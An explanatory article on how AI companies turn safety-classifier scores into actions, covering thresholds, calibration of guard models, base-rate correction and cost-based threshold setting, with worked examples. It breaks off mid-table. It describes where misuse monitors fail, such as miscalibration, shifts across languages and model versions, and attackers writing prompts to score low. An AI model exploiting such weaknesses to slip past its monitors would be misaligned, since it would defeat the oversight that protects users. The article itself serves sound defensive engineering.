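# How AI safety pipelines turn classifier scores into actions

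## The parts of a safety pipeline: score, threshold and response

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run automated systems alongside them to catch misuse. A classifier, in this setting, is a system that reads a request, an answer or a whole conversation and scores it for one defined kind of harm, such as help with a cyberattack. Anthropic, an AI company, calls its classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems" in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which is about one of its models. The score is a number or a level, and it changes nothing for the user until somebody attaches a response to it, such as a log entry, a refusal or the closing of an account. A safety pipeline is the whole chain from request to score to response.

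### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that scans a company's network for unpatched servers. The company's security staff need such a script, and so does somebody planning a break-in. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose cyber misuse as their test case partly because the harmful prompts look very much like "common and valuable defensive cybersecurity requests".

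Their classifier, built at Google DeepMind for the company's Gemini models, is a probe. That is a small model that reads the activations of the model it monitors, meaning the internal numbers the larger model computes anyway while it processes a prompt, so the check costs almost nothing extra. The probe boils the activations down to one score, and the system compares the score with a threshold, τ:

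flag = 1 if σ(probe(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here X stands for the activations, b is a constant learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When the score is above the threshold, Kramár and colleagues write, "we can run a misuse mitigation instead of naively continuing generation". The formula outputs only 1 or 0 and does not specify the mitigation.

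Suppose the request for the scanning script scores 0.62. One company logs requests that score 0.5 or higher and blocks those that score 0.9 or higher, so it logs this request and the user gets the script. Another company blocks requests that score 0.6 or higher, so its user gets a refusal. Both companies flagged the request, because a flag is a score at or above some threshold, whatever happens next. The classifier and the score are the same, but the companies have different action policies. An action policy is the written or coded rule that maps scores and context to responses.

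Some classifiers give no score to work with. Kramár and colleagues also tried handing each request to a general language model along with a detection prompt, and that method returns a yes or a no directly. A threshold still exists in some sense, buried in the wording of the prompt and the weights of the model, but an operator has no dial for it. (They got their best results by chaining the two, with the language model judging only the requests on which the probe's score was middling.)

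Responses to flagged requests vary, so a user can't predict much from the flag alone. When a biology classifier fires on a request to Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists two outcomes for a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5: some fall back to a less capable model, and the service blocks others. The company also says it is working to factor in "account trust signals", which would make the response depend on who is asking as well as what they ask.

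### Three choices that look like one

Any refusal results from three human choices: what counts as harmful, how sure the system must be before it acts, and what it then does. Users see only the result, so they can easily blame the wrong choice.

A nurse who asks for the lethal dose of a common painkiller might be refused for several reasons. The company may have defined the harm so broadly that it covers any question about lethal doses. In that case the classifier applied the definition correctly, so retraining it wouldn't help, and somebody has to rewrite the definition. Or the definition may exempt clinical questions, but the classifier gave the nurse's question a fairly low score of 0.4 and the company had set its threshold at 0.3. Then the company needs a higher threshold or a better classifier. Or the definition and the threshold may both be sensible and the question ambiguous, in which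 case a refusal was too severe a response.

Commercial products now expose these choices as separate settings. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts and answers. The customer first picks categories of harm, such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filter for child sexual abuse material is always on. For most categories, the customer then sets a confidence level. "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags content with even a slight indication of one and therefore flags the most innocent content. Google Cloud advises against "Low and above" for general content. It says the setting might suit the detection of attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in a text to make a model ignore its instructions, but it recommends starting with a higher confidence level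 even for those.

The last setting, the enforcement type, determines what happens when the service detects a violation. "Inspect only" records the violation and lets the traffic through. "Inspect and block" records it and returns a verdict to block, which the customer's application then has to carry out. Because detection and blocking are separate, customers can start with inspection alone, read the logs and adjust the levels before switching to blocking, as Google Cloud recommends.

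AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went further in June 2026 with a tool that has no enforcement setting. AWS markets it for AI agents, which may take dozens of steps on one request, each with its own level of risk (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The tool returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it "doesn't block, pass, or redact content". AWS supplies the detector, but the application's developer chooses the threshold and the response, and is presumably responsible if either is badly chosen.

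### Where the separation comes from

The idea of separating the measurement from the decision dates from the 1950s, when it was developed at the Electronic Defense Group, a University of Michigan laboratory. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there about ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who watches a varying voltage over a fixed interval and must decide whether its source was noise alone or a signal plus noise. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954), the observer is a person looking for light signals against a uniformly lit background.

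A person who reports seeing many lights may have good eyesight, or may be willing to say "yes" on weak evidence. Signal detection theory uses a separate number for each. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes". In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, an MIT progress report, Swets wrote that one of the theory's main results was that experimenters could measure changes in sensitivity separately from changes in the criterion.

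The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has a worked example. Two people study 25 faces and then look at 50, half of them new, saying for each whether they have seen it before. One person recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new ones. The other gets 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), gives a different result. It converts both rates to standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts:

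d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Both people come out at about 2.0. Their memories are equally good, and one of them just says "yes" more readily.

There is a mathematical reason why the split works, which Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, credits to Fox. Suppose an observer wants to say "yes" to as many signals as possible while paying a penalty, W, for saying "yes" to noise. The quantity to maximize is

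P(yes | signal) − W × P(yes | noise)

Each input x has some likelihood of arising when a signal is present and some likelihood of arising from noise alone. Answering "yes" to x contributes the first likelihood minus W times the second. This difference is positive when the ratio of the first likelihood to the second exceeds W, so the observer should answer "yes" whenever it does. To decide, the observer needs only the ratio, which captures everything relevant about the input, and W, which captures everything relevant about the stakes.

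Tanner drew this ideal observer as two boxes in a row, one that computes the likelihood ratio and one that decides. Lines ran from the boxes to "the larger system" that the observer serves, which set the criterion. A modern pipeline has much the same layout. The classifier corresponds to the first box, although its score only approximates a likelihood ratio. The threshold corresponds to the second box, and the company running the service is the larger system.

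The criterion should depend on both rarity and stakes, which can call for opposite adjustments. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who have reason to demand strong evidence because bombs are so rare, but also to act on weak evidence because missing one is so terrible. AI companies screening for catastrophic misuse face the same conflict.

### One classifier, every threshold

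Moving a classifier's threshold trades missed cases against false alarms without making the classifier more or less accurate. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If doctors act when the estimated probability of cancer is at least 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 and alarm 50.

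A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items a classifier catches against the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The name comes from the theory's origins in electronics. A useless classifier produces a straight diagonal because it flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate at every threshold. A good classifier's curve bows toward the corner that represents catching every harmful item with no false alarms. A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Swets proposed the ROC in 1986 as the standard for telling valid measures of accuracy from invalid ones.

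The curve is a good way to compare classifiers, but a service that blocks requests has to pick a point on it. The curve also helps readers interpret companies' announcements. If a company reports only that it halved its false alarms, readers can't tell whether it built a better classifier, which lifts the whole curve, or raised the threshold on the old one and accepted more misses.

### A running example

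A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. The service has one classifier, which could use either a low threshold, A, or a high threshold, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, of 1,000 | 950 | 700 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | about 500 |
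| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Total flags | 10,940 | about 1,200 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 58% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. People often confuse the last two, and the error is large. At threshold A, the false positive rate is 1%, but about eleven in twelve flags are wrong, because there are so many more harmless requests that 1% of them outnumber 95% of the harmful ones. Someone who confused the two measures would think that 99 flags in 100 were right.

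With r for the base rate, m for the miss rate and q for the false positive rate, the relation is

precision = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)q]

Precision thus depends on the traffic as well as on the classifier. At threshold A, the same classifier has 99% precision on a test set in which half the items are harmful, but only 8.7% on live traffic. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a system that never flags anything is correct on about 99.9% of these requests, while the classifier at threshold A makes 10,040 errors and is correct on only 99.0%.

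Threshold A is a bad choice for blocking in nearly any ordinary service, because it would refuse 9,990 legitimate requests a day to stop 950 harmful ones. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones tend to score high, so the security staff and nurses who send them would face repeated refusals. Compared with B, threshold A stops 250 more harmful requests and flags 9,490 more harmless ones, or about 38 for each additional harmful request stopped. Some harms may be grave enough to justify that many false flags, depending on how much damage each kind of error does.

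Threshold A works well for logging. The service stores 10,940 records, about 1.1% of its traffic, without refusing any requests, and it misses only 50 harmful ones. Threshold A works equally well for choosing which requests get a slower, more expensive second check, because that check then runs on 10,940 requests instead of a million. Threshold B would be worse for both purposes, since it would miss 300 harmful requests to save a little storage or computing.

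The service can also use both thresholds. Swets and colleagues noted that a decision maker with several graded actions might set two or three thresholds on one probability scale. Here the service could log requests that score at or above A and block those that score at or above B. It would still wrongly block about 500 requests a day, which may or may not be tolerable. The 9,740 requests that score between the two thresholds, only 250 of them harmful, would be logged but allowed through.

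Vendors name and divide the responses differently. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, for instance, includes masking, which replaces a name or an email address with a tag and lets the rest of the text through. Most of what services do with a score falls under one of these:

- Allow: the request goes ahead as normal.
- Log: the request goes ahead, and the service keeps a record of the flag.
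- Warn: the user sees a notice about the request or the answer.
- Reroute: a less capable model answers in place of the first, an arrangement also known as fallback.
- Review: a person looks at the flagged item and decides what to do.
- Block: the service refuses the request or withholds the answer.
- Act on the account: the company restricts, suspends or closes it, which also affects everything the user might have asked later.

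## What a classifier's score means

Each of these actions is triggered at some score, so whoever writes the action policy needs to know what the score measures. Depending on the classifier, 0.9 may be an estimated probability of harm or a rating of how severe the harm would be. Some scores only rank requests by how suspicious they are, so a request scored 0.9 is more suspicious than one scored 0.8, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

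### How classifiers produce scores

Many services use a guard model, which is a language model that its developers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a raw number called a logit for every token that might come next. To get a score from a guard model, the operator takes the logits of the two label tokens and ignores the rest. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula, in which z is a token's logit:

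P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the score is 0.88. This is the model's probability of answering "unsafe" rather than "safe". It can be read as a probability of harm only to the extent that training made the two probabilities agree. Even then, "harm" means what the people or models that labeled the training data considered harmful.

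Moderation services often return one number per category of harm. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, from the French AI company Mistral, documents a service that scores text in 11 categories, including self-harm, jailbreaking and tailored legal advice. Mistral chose the default thresholds that worked best on its internal test set, and customers can set others. Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their study because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

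Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, rates the severity of content, using a scale from 0 to 7 for text. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level reflects how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. Telling a colleague not to "keep killing yourself over this project" is level 0 for self-harm. "Some people just need to be slapped" is level 3 for violence, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is level 7.

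Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. Few training examples fitted that description, so the Qwen team had to create the label artificially. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive about borderline cases. It therefore trained pairs of models on different mixes, one strict and one loose, used them to label data that neither had been trained on, and marked an item "controversial" when their labels differed.

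Customers can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on whose labels they want to match. The Qwen team compared the modes using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful items flagged. On Aegis, a benchmark of English prompts, the largest model's F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a benchmark from OpenAI, it was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. A company could choose the better mode this way only if it had labeled examples from its own traffic.

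When a prompted general-purpose model returns only a yes or no, the operator can sometimes recover a score from the token probabilities, but that score may be of little use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At a threshold that held the false positive rate to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Operators can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models do this on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings matched the models' accuracy better than the token probabilities did, but the token probabilities were better at identifying likely mistakes.

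### Probability and severity

The expected damage from letting a request through is roughly the probability of harm times its severity, so a policy that considers only one of them will handle some requests badly. For example, a request for an insult may be almost certain to break a rule but do hardly any damage, while a chemistry question may have a 2% chance of coming from someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

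Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up" to show how the probability that content is unsafe differs from its severity. The first sentence might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a developer might consider the second worse. Under these settings, the Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, blocks content based on probability alone. A developer who wants to block only severe harms can't do so by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold limits blocking to the content most likely to be unsafe, however mild it is.

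Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a probability score and a severity score for each answer. Both run from 0.0 to 1.0, rounded to one decimal place, and the service sorts each into four levels from negligible to high. Customers can block answers with the PROBABILITY method, which uses only the probability score, or the SEVERITY method, which uses both. The guide lists SEVERITY as the default, but a Google Cloud API reference lists PROBABILITY, so customers should probably set the method themselves.

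A severity level is easy to mistake for a probability once it has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *azure content safety* describes a tool that converts Azure's severity level into a "score" in that range. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) made a similar conversion to compare commercial services with guard models, and Azure's level 4 became 0.572. They needed the numbers only to rank items, and rescaling doesn't change their order. But a developer who read 0.572 as a 57% chance of harm would be wrong, because the classifier may have rated the text moderately severe with high confidence.

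### Calibration

A classifier whose scores are meant as probabilities is calibrated if those scores match how often items are harmful. For example, about 30% of the items it scores 0.3 are harmful. To check calibration, researchers sort labeled items into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the fraction of its items labeled harmful. They plot the results in a reliability diagram, where a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal.

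Studies of guard models mostly plot a close relative of this, the classifier's confidence in its verdict against the share of verdicts that were right. A score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

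ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a guard labels 1,000 items. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 97% and it is right 85% of the time. On the other 200, its average confidence is 65% and it is right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6 percentage points.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labeled items. A T above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79, while a score of 0.5 doesn't change. The order of the scores stays the same, so the ROC curve does too. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same, but verdicts at other thresholds may change. If a service blocks at 0.9 and its engineers leave that threshold in place after scaling with T = 3, it will block only requests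 that used to score above about 0.9986.

### Measurements of guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024 and found most of them overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on models' answers, at 11.4%. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a model can detect harmful prompts well and still give poorly calibrated scores. A single word could also change a score greatly. Meta's Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the input was one space, and 18.2% when it was the word "unsafe".

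Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) again found overconfidence, particularly in Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. Average ECE was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. The guard that Lek and colleagues built had the lowest average, 8.75%. On a dataset containing only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, the largest Qwen3Guard's ECE was 23.5%.

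Hu compared general-purpose models with dedicated guards on the same items. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 12.6% to 36.8%, and the guards were better calibrated on average. A bad classifier can still have a low ECE. OLMo-2-7B had the second-lowest ECE of the six but missed 54% of the harmful items. An average ECE also doesn't show which items the errors fall on. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, so its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (an ECE of 3%) and far off on harmless ones (73%).

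The studies disagree about how well temperature scaling works. Hu found that a single temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In Liu and colleagues' main test, it barely helped with prompts, lowering WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 14.0% and leaving Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%. The data used to fit the temperature is a likelier explanation than the difference in models. Hu fitted the temperature on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, reasoning that operators often lack suitable labeled data. A company that labels a sample of its own traffic is closer to Hu's situation.

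### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the proportion of harmful items in the data used to calibrate it. Benchmarks tend to contain about half harmful items, and Hu deliberately balanced the items so that a model couldn't look good by flagging everything. In the running example, only 0.1% of requests are harmful, so the same score implies a much lower probability that a request is harmful.

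Bayes' rule gives the correction, most simply in odds:

odds of harm = likelihood ratio × odds given by the base rate

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 1 before scoring. A score of 0.9, calibrated on that set, means odds of 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds before scoring are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

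| Score, calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate | Probability of harm at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

At the lower base rate, the decision to block a request depends on differences between scores above 0.99. A service that rounds scores to one decimal place would report 1.0 both for a request that is probably harmless and for one that is almost surely harmful.

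Similarly, in the running example, 2.6% of live requests that score between the two thresholds are harmful, but about 96% would be harmful in a test set where half of all requests are harmful.

Temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate, because it multiplies the logarithm of each score's odds by a constant, while a new base rate shifts that logarithm by the same amount for every score, here 6.9. Neither adjustment changes the order of the scores, so a company can skip both if it sets its thresholds by counting errors on live traffic. It needs them to read a score as a probability, for instance to multiply it by the severity of a harm.

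Lek and colleagues' guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods, similar to the quantity Tanner's ideal observer computes. To turn the score into a probability, Lek and colleagues explicitly assume that safe and unsafe items are equally common, though they note that the real proportion is often unknown.

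The correction changes only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests. It still assumes that live requests of each kind resemble the test items of that kind. Test sets often include many harmless items that look dangerous, while most real users want help with emails or homework. High scores would then be rarer among real harmless requests than in the test, and the true probability would be above 0.9%. Attackers who write prompts to get low scores would lower the probability, because they make high scores rarer among harmful requests. The 0.9% is therefore a rough estimate, though still far better than 90%.

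### The customary threshold of 0.5

Developers often flag any text that scores above 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues tested this threshold on SEA-SafeguardBench, a set of 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Part of the set comes from existing English safety tests, which were machine-translated and then edited by annotators. For the rest, native speakers wrote prompts about local festivals, public figures and taboos, or labeled requests for content that might offend local norms.

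Three models were tested as classifiers at different thresholds. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, guard models that their developers had fine-tuned for the task, both had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. Gemma 3 27B is a general-purpose Google model that was only prompted to classify. Its results barely changed with the threshold, and it tended to flag too much at every threshold.

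Overconfident guards probably need such a low threshold because they are often overconfident when they label something safe. In a separate test of pairs that combined a harmful prompt with a safe answer, Llama Guard 3 labeled both parts safe 41% of the time. A lower threshold catches some of the harmful items that got low scores. Tasawong and colleagues also expected middling scores for items that annotators had marked "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, but the guards gave mostly extreme ones.

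These results don't make 0.1 a good threshold for a live service, because F1 depends on precision, which depends on the base rate. Most of this data was close to balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. In each language, 349 of the 600 general prompts were harmful, as were half of the prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics. In the running example, the low threshold A has an F1 of 0.97 on half-harmful data, and the high threshold B has an F1 of 0.82. On live traffic, A's F1 falls to 0.16 and B's to 0.64, so B becomes the better threshold.

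### New versions and other languages

A threshold is set on one classifier's scale, and retraining the classifier changes that scale. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared thresholds across six models built for a task outside safety, deciding whether an assistant should offer a suggestion. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% ranged from 0.205 for one model to 0.725 for another. In the worst case, a model lost 28 points of F1 when it used another model's threshold. Mistral warns customers that it keeps improving its moderation model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

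Thresholds can also fail when the classifier stays the same but the data change. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for several prompted models so that each would flag 5% of harmless training items. On a different safety benchmark, their false positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 52.1%. For prompted classifiers, even an edit to the prompt can amount to a new version. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", some models went from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse, in four of 12 tests.

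Translation has similar effects. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that error rates shifted significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. On Tasawong and colleagues' general prompts, classifiers also ranked harmful items above harmless ones less reliably in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. A new threshold can't fix that, because it doesn't change how the classifier ranks the items.

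Separate thresholds for each language help only if there is enough data to set them. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested this on two language tasks unrelated to safety, allowing errors on at most 5% of the items the system decided by itself. The threshold chosen on English broke this limit in 12 of 51 languages on one task and in all 15 on the other. Thresholds fitted to each language from about a hundred labeled items also broke it in 47% of trials on the 51-language task.

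A company can carry over the target, such as a false positive rate of 0.05%, but then has to find the score that meets it on the new scale. This takes a lot of traffic when errors are rare. If 1% of the running example's requests were in Burmese, threshold B would produce about five false flags a day in that language, and someone who reads Burmese would have to separate them from the roughly seven correct ones. After a month the company would have about 150 false flags, enough for a fair estimate if the traffic hadn't drifted in the meantime.

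## Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

A service that either blocks or answers each request can make a mistake by blocking a harmless request (a false block) or answering a harmful one (a miss). If the company can say how much worse one mistake is than the other, it can find the best threshold with a short calculation.

### The two-action rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for the calculation and uses examples from banking. The principle is to take the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false block and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

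Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The service should block when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a miss at 5 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/6, or 16.7%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false block, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Given those costs, a service is right to refuse a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan similarly notes that a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

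The costs of errors also change which cases are doubtful. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, having people review the items closest to the 16.7% threshold left less risk in the remaining items than having them review those closest to 50%. Reviewing those closest to 50% was slightly worse than reviewing items picked at random.

The formula has no separate term for the base rate because p already includes it. This makes the formula easy to misuse with a score calibrated on test data in which half the requests are harmful. In the running example, where 0.1% of requests are harmful, a 1% probability of harm corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A company that set its threshold at a score of 0.01 instead would block requests with as little as a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful.

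Overconfident scores cause similar trouble. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold doesn't guarantee any error rate when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. For classifiers that rank items well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, Elkan recommended finding the cutoff by experiment. A company can do this by trying many thresholds on labeled traffic, adding up the cost of the errors at each, and keeping the one with the lowest total.

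### When correct decisions have costs too

The general version of the rule uses a cost matrix with four cells, one for each combination of action and truth. Write C_TP for the cost of blocking a harmful request and C_TN for the cost of allowing a harmless one. The same comparison of expected costs gives

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

The first bracket is how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to allow it, and the second is how much worse it is to allow a harmful request than to block it. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If blocking a harmless request were no worse than allowing it, the best policy would be to block every request, with no need for a classifier.

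The extra cells matter because blocking doesn't always prevent the harm. Suppose a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks, but half of the people whose harmful requests are blocked find the same help elsewhere. Blocking a harmful request is then still as bad as 49.5 false blocks on average, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical equivalent, in which a drug to prevent heart attacks carries a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with at least a 10% risk should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%.

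Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $100 payment, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is just under 4%. An AI service that estimates severity separately from probability could likewise set a lower threshold for requests that would do more damage.

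Elkan warns that people often fill in the matrix inconsistently because they measure the cells from different starting points. If answering a nurse's question is worth 1, a company can record a benefit of 1 for answering or a cost of 1 for refusing. If it records both, it counts the same loss twice, which raises a 1% threshold to about 2%.

### The running example and the ROC curve

In the running example, moving from threshold B to threshold A adds about 38 false blocks for each miss it prevents, so A is better if a miss does more harm than about 38 false blocks.

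Elkan's rule gives the same answer. At a cost ratio of 38, the rule is to block requests with at least a 1 in 39 (2.6%) chance of being harmful. Of the 9,740 requests that score between the two thresholds, 2.6% are harmful, so at that ratio the total cost is the same whether or not the service blocks them.

The ratio also appears on the ROC curve, as the slope of a line. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two points on the graph have the same expected cost if the line joining them has this slope, where r is the base rate:

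slope = [C_FP × (1 − r)] / [C_FN × r]

The best threshold is at the point where the highest line with that slope touches the curve. In their example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by five to one. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, and such a steep line touches the curve near the left edge, where there are few false alarms. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the line touches the curve much further up. The slope equals W, the penalty that Tanner's ideal observer receives for saying "yes" to noise.

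In the running example, the slope is 999 divided by the cost ratio. Moving from B to A raises the share of harmful requests caught by 25 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.95 points, so the line between them has a slope of about 26.3. A cost ratio of 38 gives the same slope, since 999/38 is also about 26.3.

An outsider can use the slope to work out the relative weight a threshold gives to misses and false blocks. A common method, the Youden index, picks the threshold that maximizes the share of harmful items caught minus the share of harmless items flagged, which amounts to using a slope of 1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses it to choose what it calls the optimal threshold for several guardrail classifiers. Half of that study's test data is harmful, so a slope of 1 treats the two errors as equally bad. On traffic where 0.1% of items are harmful, the same slope treats a miss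 as 999 times worse than a false block, which a developer who copied the method might never have intended.

### Comparing classifiers over a range of costs

The cost approach is hard to apply because hardly anyone knows the costs. It isn't obvious how many wrongly refused nurses would be as bad as one successful break-in. Provost and Fawcett wrote that costs and base rates are seldom known precisely and often change, so they proposed using a range of slopes instead of a single one. If a company knows only that a miss is as bad as 5 to 30 false blocks, it should still choose B over A. If the range is 50 to 5,000, it should choose A. It needs a more precise figure only if its range includes 38.

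Medical researchers do this systematically with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. The method starts from the probability at which a person would act. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and the doctor is treating a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold probability, p_t, then sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of result:

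net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where n is the number of cases. The unit is true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cancers per 100 patients without a single unnecessary biopsy. A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t for each classifier, along with two baselines, treating everybody and treating nobody. In the hypothetical study that Vickers and colleagues use, a statistical model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where it is better to do a biopsy on everyone.

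The same calculation for the running example gives the scores below. Each score is the number of harmful requests stopped per day minus the number of false blocks, converted to harmful requests at the exchange rate. Blocking nothing always scores 0.

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold probability | Block at A | Block at B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −9,040 | 200 | −998,000 |
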